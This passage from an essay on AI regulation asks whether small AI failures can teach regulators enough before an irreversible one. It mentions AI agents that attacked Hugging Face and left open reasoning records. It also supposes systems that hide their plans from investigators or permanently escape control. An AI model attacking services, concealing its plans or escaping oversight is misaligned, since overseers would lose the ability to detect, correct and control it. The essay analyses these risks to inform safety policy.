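If only 1% of serious failures were irreversible, the chance would be about 95%. But if regulators needed 50 failures, still far fewer than aviation has had, it would fall back to about 61%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the share of irreversible failures would probably rise as models became more capable.

The smaller failures also have to resemble the large one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned openly about what they were doing, so investigators could learn a lot from their records. A system that concealed its plans might fail in a way those records don't reveal.

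Researchers can deliberately cause some failures in a contained setting, much as engineers break parts on a test bench. Regulators can learn from these failures without waiting for a disaster, but only about models weak enough to contain. The rule would have to work without correction for the first system that could permanently escape control.
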